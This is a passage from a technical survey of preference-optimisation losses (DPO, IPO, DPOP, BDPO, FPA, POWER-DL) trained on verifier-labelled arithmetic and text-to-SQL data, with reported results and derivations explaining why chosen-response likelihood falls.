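|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
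| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

ILR uses the comparisons to correct the demonstrations instead of using them to train the policy. Each round splits the demonstrations into two halves, finetunes one model on each half, and has each model write new answers for the half it has not seen. The judge compares each new answer with the existing one, and the new answer replaces the old one if the judge prefers it, up to 15% of the dataset per round. A fresh model is then trained from the original pretrained weights on the corrected set, so it can differ greatly from the previous model without carrying over its errors. Replacing answers without the judge's comparisons reduced accuracy, so even unreliable comparisons helped.

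A smaller study with human workers gave a similar result. The workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. ILR improved the model over two rounds, while performance under DPO with a small $\beta$ rose quickly and then levelled off.

Ties, where both answers are correct or both are wrong, also do less harm in ILR than in DPO. On GSM8K, ILR compares only answers with different final numbers, which rules out most pairs with two correct answers. If both answers are wrong and the judge picks the new one, ILR replaces one wrong demonstration with another, and the dataset's accuracy stays the same. DPO would make one wrong answer more probable relative to the other. ILR improves the data as long as the judge picks the correct answer more than half the time when only one is correct. The LLM verifier on MATH-500 would probably meet this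 condition.

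## Arithmetic answers checked against a key

Grade-school arithmetic is well suited to a verifier because each problem has a single number as its answer, and checkers that compare numbers with a key seldom accept a wrong one. But when Pang and colleagues ran plain DPO on pairs labeled by exact match, the model scored lower than after ordinary finetuning on human-written solutions. Wrong labels are probably not the cause, so the loss itself is the more likely one.

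### Four rounds on GSM8K

The term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen solution, the loss that supervised finetuning minimises, divided by the solution's length:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the chosen solution, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. They tried four values of $\alpha$ and settled on 1. Each of the four rounds started from the previous round's model and also used it as the reference model. A round had 55,000 to 60,000 pairs and ran for at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs.

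| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Finetuning on human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| Finetuning on passing solutions | 65.2% |
| Plain DPO | 61.8% |
| Plain DPO after finetuning on passing solutions | 60.3% |
| DPO with NLL, round 1 | 73.1% |
| DPO with NLL, round 2 | 78.0% |
| DPO with NLL, round 3 | 81.1% |
| DPO with NLL, round 4 | 81.6% |

Plain DPO and round 1 used the same pairs, so the 11.3-point gap between them comes from the added term. Finetuning on the passing solutions first was not a substitute for that term. Plain DPO then reached 60.3%, while the combined loss reached 73.1% with or without this finetuning. Training on the rejected solutions also helped. Finetuning on passing solutions alone made the failing ones more probable too, and accuracy stopped at 65.2%.

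Doubling the number of pairs in round 1 gave 74.8%, less than a second round with fresh samples. Every round used the same problems, and the gain per round shrank from 17.5 points to 0.5. Some of the improvement probably came from raising the probability of correct answers the model could already find, since a majority vote over 32 samples scored 70.7% before this training. The scores are also dated. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base, with about a seventeenth of the parameters, gets 75.5% on GSM8K without this training.

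The same recipe also worked on two other tasks over three rounds. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 20.8%, while plain DPO left it at 12.4%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 86.7%, while plain DPO reached 82.8%. Accuracy on ARC rose even though some of the chosen solutions must have reached the right letter by luck, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

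Plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions on GSM8K and barely raised it on MATH and ARC-Challenge. Yet it improved accuracy by 6.2 points on GSM8K and not at all on MATH. Falling likelihood is therefore a poor predictor of how much plain DPO will hurt accuracy on a task, although the NLL term helped on all three datasets.

### Certain labels and unlimited margins

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response is certain to win only if its reward is infinitely higher than the other response's. When a label is certain, the policy can therefore match it only by giving the rejected response a probability of zero. Azar and colleagues raised this problem in the 2023 paper that introduced IPO. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that it occurs for every positive $\beta$.

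A larger $\beta$ reduces how far the policy moves for a given loss. A loss of 0.01 on one pair requires a margin of about 4.6. To reach it, the chosen response's log-probability must rise by 4.6 relative to the rejected one's at $\beta=1$, and by 46 at $\beta=0.1$. Neither value gives training a stopping point, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Fisch and colleagues say that $\beta$ can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate solution but cannot change which solution it approaches.

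They also describe the policies that minimize the DPO loss. Suppose each response appears in only one pair and the policy can adjust each response's probability separately. The loss then reaches its lowest value whenever every rejected response has a probability of zero and every chosen response has a probability above zero, however small. Some of these policies put nearly all their probability on responses that appear in no pair.

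This outcome is easier to reach with a deterministic checker than with human raters, because the checker never marks the same response as chosen in one pair and rejected in another.

The result concerns the end point of unlimited training, but real runs stop early. Fisch and colleagues compared DPO with methods that aim for finite reward differences on a summarisation task. These methods did clearly better than DPO when the labels were spuriously correlated with length, and about as well on unbiased data. An unlimited target may do little harm in a short run with clean labels.

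Older methods had this problem less severely. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues attributed the difference to the separate reward model, which DPO leaves out. Fitting that model provides regularisation, which restrains how strongly the policy responds to the data. A fitted reward model assigns finite scores even to pairs on which every label agrees.

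IPO's squared loss restores a finite target for the margin. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives a form in which that target is one half instead of 1, but the difference is only scaling. Fisch and colleagues train the policy so that the difference between two implicit rewards matches the difference between two explicit ones. If a verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the natural target for every pair is therefore 1.

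A target margin of 1 is large at $\beta=0.1$, where it multiplies the odds of a passing response against a failing one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If every passing response gained equally on every failing one, a policy with a 10% pass rate would end at 99.96%, so even an infinite margin would add only 0.04 percentage points.

### Where the probability goes

Even a finite target fixes only the difference between two responses. Take one pair in which both responses start with a probability of 0.10 and $\beta$ is 0.1. During training the chosen response falls to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.0005. The margin is then

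$$m = 0.1\left(\log\frac{0.05}{0.10} - \log\frac{0.0005}{0.10}\right) = 0.1 \log 100 \approx 0.46$$

The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.49, although the chosen response has become half as likely. The table compares this outcome with two others.

| Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss | Probability moved to other responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
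| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 0.1995 | 0.0005 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same loss, even though the chosen response is 50 times less likely in the third. Moving all the lost probability to the chosen response, as in the last row, lowers the loss by only another 0.05. IPO would also give the second and third rows the same loss, and both are close to its target of one half. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls the ratio of the two probabilities but not how far either one moves from the reference model.

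Whether the missing 0.15 does harm depends on where it goes. If it goes to other correct solutions, accuracy rises, but the loss doesn't ensure this because it contains only the two responses in the pair.

Fisch and colleagues work out a case in which training goes wrong. Their policy is a bag-of-words model, which assigns each token a fixed probability regardless of its position. If the chosen response is "48 + 24 = 72" and the rejected one is "48 + 24 = 62", they differ only in the last token, so training raises the probability of 72 at every position. The most probable five-token response becomes "72 72 72 72 72", and the chosen response eventually becomes very unlikely. A language model takes account of order, so it would not fail this crudely, but the example shows that the closer two responses are, the more the update concentrates on a few tokens.

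A policy with too little flexibility can fail in another way. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and the responses' probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Almost all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. DPO correctly raises $\theta$ to favor the first, but this also lowers the probability of the second, which is the best of the three. With $\beta=2$, the best response's probability falls from 33% to about 19%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. This happens at the minimum of the loss, with unlimited data and finite margins, so neither early stopping nor IPO's target would address it.

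Some fall in likelihood is to be expected even in a healthy run. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the change in log-probability is always negative if the policy has moved at all:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The chosen responses can still become more probable if only the rejected ones become less probable. There is less room for this after finetuning on the chosen solutions, because the reference model's responses then mostly resemble them. Pang and colleagues saw the probability of the chosen solutions fall most clearly when they had finetuned on those solutions first.

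### Solutions that share their tokens

The margin allows the chosen response to become less probable, but that does not explain why this happens. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the drop to "gradient entanglement". An update that makes one response less probable also changes the probability of the other, because the same parameters produce both.

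Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the directions in parameter space that raise the chosen and the rejected response fastest. After one small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta_l \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the step size times $\beta\sigma(-m)$. The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when both responses depend on the parameters in a similar way. If it exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen response loses probability. The numbers below are illustrative.

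| $\|g_w\|^2$ | $\|g_l\|^2$ | $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | $+2C$ | $-7C$ |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | $-1C$ | $-4C$ |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | $+4C$ | $+1C$ |

The margin grows in every row, though both responses fall in the second row and both rise in the third. The rise in the third row would be a problem if the aim were to suppress the rejected response.

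Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem are especially likely to have similar gradients, since they repeat the same quantities and phrases. Suppose the chosen solution to the clips problem has "half of 48 is 24 clips" and the rejected one has "half of 48 is 26 clips". DPO raises the probability of 24 and lowers that of 26, as intended. It also raises the probability of "clips" after 24 and lowers it after 26, and these updates interfere because the two contexts are so similar.

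The downward push can be larger than the upward one. Suppose the model gives "clips" a probability of 0.9 after 24 and 0.7 after 26. The gradient with respect to a token's raw score is one minus its probability, so the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.3. If the two contexts shared their scores completely, the net change would be −0.2, and "clips" would become less likely in the correct solution too. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for two responses that differ in one token. The probabilities of the tokens before the difference stay the same, the differing token in the chosen response becomes more likely, and every shared token after it becomes less likely. If the shared ending is long enough, the chosen response becomes less likely overall.

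The proof assumes that the shared tokens are more probable in the chosen response than in the rejected one. That seems reasonable for text that follows from a correct step, but less so for stock phrases, which a model would write after either a correct or an incorrect number.

Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. Training raised the probability of the chosen response when it was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". It lowered that probability when "sentiment" followed the label, and lowered it more when "sentiment based on my judgement" did. By the same logic, a model that answered arithmetic problems with a single-token number would probably avoid this drop, which arises when the model also writes out its reasoning.

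Oh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in mathematics by comparing the updates from preferred and dispreferred responses on MATH, on film reviews and on Anthropic's dialogue data about helpful and harmless behaviour. The two updates opposed each other far more on MATH than on the other two datasets. Incorrect solutions also had consistently larger gradients than correct ones, so the second row of the table is the likely case.

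### The dispute over the likelihood term

The NLL term changes the condition under which the chosen response rises. The inner product no longer has to stay below $\|g_w\|^2$, only below that quantity multiplied by

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)}$$

For a solution of 100 tokens, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is 1.2 at the start of training and 3.1 at a margin of 3. The protection therefore grows with the margin. The same factor makes it harder for the rejected response's probability to fall.

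*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) treats that growth as a defect. DPO's push on the chosen response weakens as the margin widens, while the push from the NLL term stays constant, so the NLL term comes to dominate the update and can carry the policy far from the reference model. By the paper's calculation, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the NLL term's push on the chosen response is at least ten times as strong as DPO's from the start.

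That figure applies to an NLL term that is not divided by length. Pang and colleagues divided theirs by length, so a 100-token solution gets an NLL push of 0.01, compared with 0.05 from DPO at zero margin. The two pushes are equal at a margin of about 2.2, and the NLL push is larger only above that. The objection applies to both versions, but the problem appears later in the length-normalised one.

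The result of the worked example also changes. Halving the chosen response's probability adds 0.69 to an NLL term that is not divided by length, which is more than the 0.20 reduction in the DPO loss. For a 100-token response, the length-normalised term rises by only 0.007, so the combined loss would still fall. In that form, the NLL term favours widening the margin without lowering the chosen response's probability, but training can still lower it.

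The strongest evidence against the term comes from Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. They trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B, a small Google model, to solve problems over several turns with a Python interpreter. An answer check supplied the labels, and a filter removed passing solutions whose last code run had failed. Their version of DPO leaves the interpreter's messages out of the loss. They first finetuned the model for three epochs (passes through the data) on 510,000 worked solutions, then ran three rounds of DPO.

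| Starting model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three epochs of finetuning | None | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| | DPO, three rounds | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| | DPO with NLL, three rounds | 81.7% | 49.5% |
| 100 steps of finetuning | None | 50.8% | 23.7% |
| | DPO, one round | 57.8% | 27.9% |
| | DPO with NLL, one round | 61.0% | 30.1% |

The NLL term lowered the well-trained model's score by 2.2 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH, but it helped the barely trained model. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the term is useful when the starting model has had too little finetuning on the task. Llama-2-70B-Chat would fit that description, since it had received no special training on arithmetic before Pang and colleagues used it.

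Higher likelihood of the chosen solutions did not go with higher accuracy here either. At step 200 of the third round, the chosen solutions had an average log-probability of −126 with the NLL term and −166 without it. The rejected solutions averaged −222 with the term and −350 without it. The model trained without the term was more accurate, even though it gave its chosen solutions a lower probability, and it had a wider gap between chosen and rejected solutions. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the NLL term narrows the range of solutions the model samples, which leaves less to learn from in the next round. With the term, the best model came from round 2.

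Their explanation about the starting model is plausible but incomplete. The term helped in a one-round test and hurt in a three-round test, so the number of rounds may explain part of the difference. Their explanation also fits poorly with Pang and colleagues' result that finetuning on passing solutions first did nothing to close the gap, although that finetuning was much lighter than finetuning on 510,000 solutions.

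The amount of DPO training may matter as well. Plain DPO may need less protection if training stops before the likelihoods have fallen far. Xiong and colleagues usually found their best model between steps 150 and 600, at 32 pairs per step, so it had seen fewer than 20,000 pairs, while Pang and colleagues allowed up to 80,000. Xiong and colleagues also used learning rates of 2e-7 to 4e-7 and found that at 1e-6 the model's reasoning collapsed after a few steps.

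### Penalties and floors

Several losses protect the chosen response without a constant NLL term. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(m - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r_\theta(y_w))\big)$$

In the worked example, halving the chosen response's probability makes its implicit reward −0.069. With $\lambda=10$ the penalty is 0.69, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.82 instead of falling to 0.49. However, if the rejected response became more than 2,048 times less likely, that would offset the penalty, and the loss would fall below its starting value even with the chosen response's probability halved. Cho and colleagues object that DPOP keeps DPO's basic weakness, since reducing the rejected response's probability to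 zero minimises the loss almost regardless of the chosen response's probability.

Their alternative, bounded DPO (BDPO), replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The second part never changes, so pushing the rejected response towards zero brings only a limited benefit. With $\lambda=0.5$, the move to 0.05 and 0.0005 leaves the loss at 0.69, slightly above where it began. For a single pair, if the loss falls at every step, the chosen response provably keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. *SLIME* (2026) combines related ideas without a reference model. It has a finetuning term for the chosen response, a term for the rejected response that switches off while that response keeps a sufficient baseline probability, and a margin term with no gradient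 beyond a fixed limit.

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning preferences, and tested it on GSM8K. BDPO scored 29.95%, DPOP 29.04%, plain DPO 27.45% and DPO with NLL 26.91%. They ran each configuration once. With 1,319 test problems, a score near 28% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the order of these four methods is uncertain.

### Seven losses on three models

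In a broader comparison, Oh and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each MATH training problem, trained on this fixed set with different losses, and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. Besides the DPO variants, they tested Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad. They also tested a simple offline policy gradient, which raises the probability of correct solutions and lowers that of incorrect ones without pairing them. Future Policy Approximation (FPA) is their modification of that policy gradient.

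| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.75% | 43.56% | 29.63% |
| Finetuning | 40.79% | 45.73% | 28.96% |
| DPO | 47.85% | 45.58% | 29.66% |
| DPO with NLL (RPO) | 45.30% | 45.65% | 29.49% |
| DPOP | 44.94% | 47.15% | 25.04% |
| KTO | 46.23% | 46.36% | 29.32% |
| Offline policy gradient | 46.26% | 47.38% | 29.67% |
| FPA | 51.77% | 49.39% | 30.86% |

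The NLL term lowered the score by 2.6 points on the first model and made almost no difference on the other two. It helped Qwen3-4B-Base by 3.6 points on GSM8K but hurt it on the other six benchmarks. DPOP scored higher than DPO on one model and lower on two, including by 4.6 points on Llama. These runs used one round of training on stored solutions, so they do not test the repeated sampling that took Pang and colleagues from 73.1% to 81.6%. The results suggest that their 11-point gain from the NLL term depended heavily on the model and the setup.

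FPA starts from a weakness in the offline policy gradient, which weights each solution by the geometric mean of its token probabilities under the current policy. An incorrect solution gets less weight as it becomes less likely, but by then the tokens it shares with correct solutions have lost probability too. FPA reduces the weight earlier by estimating where the policy is heading. It takes the model's raw token scores $h_\theta$ and extends their movement away from the reference model's scores:

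$$h_{\text{future}} = h_\theta + \lambda\,(h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose each token of an incorrect solution is a choice between two options, and training has lowered the probability of the option used from 0.9 to 0.8. The ordinary weight is 0.8, while FPA gives 0.64 with $\lambda=1$ and 0.44 with $\lambda=2$. FPA uses the estimate only to set the size of the update and still computes the gradient from the current policy.

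The forecast is fairly accurate. Oh and colleagues took the policy after 5,000 steps, extended it with $\lambda=2$, and compared it with the actual policy after 20,000 steps. The KL divergence between the two policies was 0.67, compared with 12.69 without the extension. In longer runs, the ordinary policy gradient lost accuracy sharply at around 14,000 steps, as the probabilities of both correct and incorrect solutions fell. FPA stayed relatively stable and kept the correct solutions close to their original probability.

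Smaller updates do not explain the gain. On Qwen3-4B-Base, halving the penalty on incorrect solutions gave an average of 45.1%, slightly below the unmodified policy gradient. Adding a KL penalty gave 48.4%. Using the forecast weights only for incorrect solutions gave 47.9%. Using them only for correct solutions made training collapse to 18.6%, because those solutions were forecast to keep losing probability, which weakened the updates that supported them. These results fit the entanglement account, though none of the tests directly varied the number of shared tokens.

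Comparing single steps instead of whole solutions is another way to keep shared text out of the update. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way on Math-Step-DPO-10K, an existing set of step-level preferences. DPO averaged 44.2% and FPA 47.3%, both lower than when trained on whole solutions, possibly because the model had not generated these steps itself. On three code-generation benchmarks, FPA led DPO by 1.3 points for both Qwen3-4B-Base and the Llama model. For Qwen, FPA's lead over DPO in mathematics was three times as large.

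## Database queries checked by running them

Text-to-SQL means turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A program can check the model's query by running it and a reference query on the same database and comparing the records they return. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, used this check to label pairs for ten open models. Training on those pairs with plain DPO lowered the accuracy of six. Many queries from the model they examined most closely no longer ran after this training. The check would have failed all of them, so the loss is again more likely than the labels to be the cause.

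### Ten models on Bird

The Bird benchmark has 9,428 training questions and 1,534 development questions about large, realistic databases. Liu and colleagues finetuned models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on the reference queries for four epochs, then sampled 16 queries per training question from each model. A query counted as correct only if its results completely matched those of the reference query. For each question with both correct and incorrect queries, they drew one of each at random. They then ran DPO for eight epochs with $\beta=0.1$ on the resulting pairs, roughly 1,500 to 2,500 per model.

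They then repeated the experiments with reasoning steps added to the training targets. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each question with its reference query and had it write 16 step-by-step solutions for each question. The average training target grew from 44 tokens to 404, but the verifier still checked only the final query. The table gives accuracy under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token.

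| Model | Query only: finetuned | Query only: after DPO | With reasoning: finetuned | With reasoning: after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-llm-7B | 51.8% | 51.2% | 54.3% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 59.8% | 56.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 59.0% | 57.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.3% | 63.5% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Deepseek-coder-6.7B | 60.6% | 60.9% | 61.5% | 63.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 55.7% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
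| CodeLlama-13B | 60.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.6% | 61.3% | 60.8% | 63.4% |
| CodeS-7B | 56.8% | 56.6% | 56.7% | 57.5% |
| CodeS-15B | 58.3% | 58.2% | 58.6% | 61.1% |

Most of the changes from DPO without reasoning are small enough to be chance, and they average −0.2 points. The contrast with the reasoning runs is more reliable, since all ten models gained with reasoning, by 2.6 points on average. Finetuning on reasoning does not explain these gains by itself, because five of the ten models scored lower with reasoning than without it before DPO.

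Plain DPO looks better when the models sample their answers. At a temperature of 1.0, it raised the average accuracy of all ten query-only models, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. It seems to have moved probability from wrong queries to correct ones without improving the models' first choices. The accuracy of a majority vote over 16 samples fell for six models, though not the same six.

Liu and colleagues tried several fixes on Qwen2.5-7B before turning to reasoning. Adding a finetuning loss on the correct queries gave 60.0%, and replacing DPO with KTO gave 59.8%, against 58.8% before preference training. The likelihood term that was worth 11 points on GSM8K was worth about one here. They also varied $\beta$:

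| Training data | Before DPO | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 58.8% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 57.8% |
| With reasoning | 57.4% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 61.9% |

They conclude that the query-only model is highly sensitive to $\beta$, but the spread is only 1.4 points, so some of it may be noise. If the only problem were that the policy moved too far, the larger $\beta$ should have helped, but it didn't help.

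### Rising implicit reward, broken queries

After each epoch of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues sampled new queries and computed their average implicit reward. In the query-only run, accuracy peaked and then fell while the implicit reward kept rising, whereas both levelled off in the reasoning run.

Without reasoning, DPO raised the share of queries that would not execute from 2.0% to 19.6% and the average query length from 173 to 219 characters. With reasoning, the share fell from 7.6% to 5.1%, and the average length rose only from 178 to 182 characters. The 19.6% probably comes from a late checkpoint or from sampled queries rather than from the greedy run that scored 59.0%, because in the greedy error analysis DPO introduced only two new syntax errors and seven new references to nonexistent tables or columns.

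One of the broken queries switches to Chinese in the middle of a condition, although the training data contained no Chinese. The Chinese text states the right condition, but the database cannot run it. Another query repeats the word "alignment" hundreds of times. The implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a high score can be traced to individual tokens. In one non-executable query, the policy assigned an exceptionally high reward to a wrong token that never occurred in the training data.

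Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking and say that the implicit reward model mistakenly believes its outputs are improving. There is a simpler reading. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the implicit reward is a measure of distance from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

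This quantity is never negative, and it rises whenever the policy moves further away, whether the queries get better or worse. (The match is only approximate if the sampling left out improbable tokens.) So the rising curve mostly reflects drift. The flat curve in the reasoning run suggests the policy had nearly stopped moving.

### Why this is not exploitation of the verifier

A policy exploits a verifier by producing wrong outputs that pass. A query that does not run cannot pass, and accuracy on the development set, measured by the same comparison of results, fell. If the verifier had scored the new queries during training, it would have labeled the broken ones as failing.

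In offline training, the verifier labels the stored queries once, and from then on only the loss guides the policy. With about 1,500 pairs, that loss depends directly on some 3,000 queries. It keeps falling as the margin grows, without limit, and it puts no direct constraint on the probability of any other query. This leads to over-optimization, in which training keeps improving its own objective after the outputs have stopped improving. Liu and colleagues considered online methods infeasible because running so many queries takes too much memory and processor time.

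When training lowers the probability of both stored queries, the lost probability goes to other text. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) notes that almost any such shift is catastrophic when only a few responses are correct. SQL fits this description well because nearly every string of text is an invalid query.

The same pattern appears when models are trained on human preferences, without a verifier. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the models' win rate against human-written summaries rose and then fell. When the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter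 of one epoch, though IPO was less affected. Training on Bird for eight epochs gives this decline far more time to occur, although the Bird dataset is also much smaller.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and measured how often the implicit reward ranked unseen pairs correctly. That accuracy kept improving while the win rate of the policy's own responses peaked and then declined, so memorising the training pairs is not a sufficient explanation for the decline. A policy can write worse responses even as it gets better at ranking stored responses that it did not write.

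Their remedy adds a term computed on fresh samples, with the policy's own implicit reward as the score. Its gradient is proportional to

$$\Big(1-\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}\Big)\,\hat r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\hat r_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward, $\beta_1$ is its scale and $\beta_2$ is the scale of the penalty for drift. This looks risky for text-to-SQL. If $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$, the term reinforces whatever the policy has already made more probable, which in the Bird run included broken queries. Running each fresh query would give a more reliable score, at the cost that put Liu and colleagues off.

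### Thin coverage and POWER-DL

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, analyse how a preference dataset that covers some responses poorly can mislead training. They distinguish two cases:

- Type I reward hacking: a poor response with little data looks good by chance, and the policy moves towards it.
- Type II reward hacking: a good response with little data looks bad by chance, and the policy abandons it.

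Take three responses, A, B and C. The data compare A with others many times but include C in only one comparison, against A. C's reward is 1 lower than A's, so under the Bradley-Terry model C still beats A 27% of the time. If C wins that single comparison, no other pair contradicts the label, and DPO keeps raising C's probability relative to A's. Type II is the reverse case, in which the starting policy rightly favours C and DPO lowers C's probability because of one unlucky loss.

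Rashidinejad and Tian construct problems with three possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. In these problems, there is a probability of about 10% or more that this lowers the average reward of DPO, IPO and SimPO by more than 0.15. Staying close to the reference model does not prevent the drop. In their Type II problem, adding a likelihood term to DPO does not help either.

The analysis assumes that each label is a random draw, but a database returns the same verdict every time. Chance can still enter through the choice of questions and samples. Suppose a stylistic habit is unrelated to correctness and occurs in just one of the two queries in each of three pairs. The chance that it falls on the chosen side all three times is one in eight. With 20 such pairs, it is about one in a million. A small dataset has many rare habits, so some will seem to indicate a correct query, and nothing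 in DPO stops it from continuing to reward them. The growth in query length might have started this way, though nobody has tested that.

The remedy has two parts. The first, POWER, drops the reference model, divides log-probabilities by length, and adds a likelihood term with weight $\eta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POWER}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)+1}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)+1}{|y_l|}\right]\right) - \eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

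Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this competes with the best policy that the data cover well, which addresses Type I. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) gives a guarantee that also depends on how well the data cover the best policy's responses. Neither guarantee is much help for a policy whose good responses are missing from the data.

The second part, dynamic labels (the "DL" in POWER-DL), addresses Type II. Each label $l$ starts at 1 and moves a little at every step towards a value at which the pair's gradient would be zero. If all comparisons of a pair agree, that value is $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the policy already gives the preference. In the simplified setting of the proof, each response has its own parameter and $m$ is the difference between two of them. The gradient is then proportional to $l-\sigma(m)$, and the total change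 in the margin works out as

$$m_{\text{end}} - m_{\text{start}} = \frac{\alpha q}{\gamma}\,(1-l_{\text{end}})$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $q$ is the share of comparisons that involve this pair, and $\gamma$ is the speed at which labels move. Starting from zero, the margin ends near 0.05 if $\alpha q/\gamma$ is 0.1 and near 1.6 if it is 10. A rare pair hardly moves the policy, and even a common pair with unanimous labels has a stopping point, which plain DPO lacks.

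That stopping point might suit verifier labels, but the main guarantee doesn't cover it. The proof shows that well-covered pairs converge to the preferences in the data at a rate that depends on the product of the two sides' win shares. With a deterministic verifier, one share is zero, so the guaranteed rate is also zero. In practice, Bird also supplies only one pair per question, so frequency alone cannot separate reliable pairs from unreliable ones.

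In experiments with Llama-3-8B on general preference data, POWER-DL beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. Rashidinejad and Tian also tested the models on GSM8K, which they had not trained on directly. Across four setups, SimPO lowered accuracy by up to 13.7 points, DPO by up to 4.6, and POWER-DL by at most 0.6. The preference labels came from human ratings and trained models, so it is unknown how well POWER-DL works with labels from executed queries.

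### Timeouts and small databases

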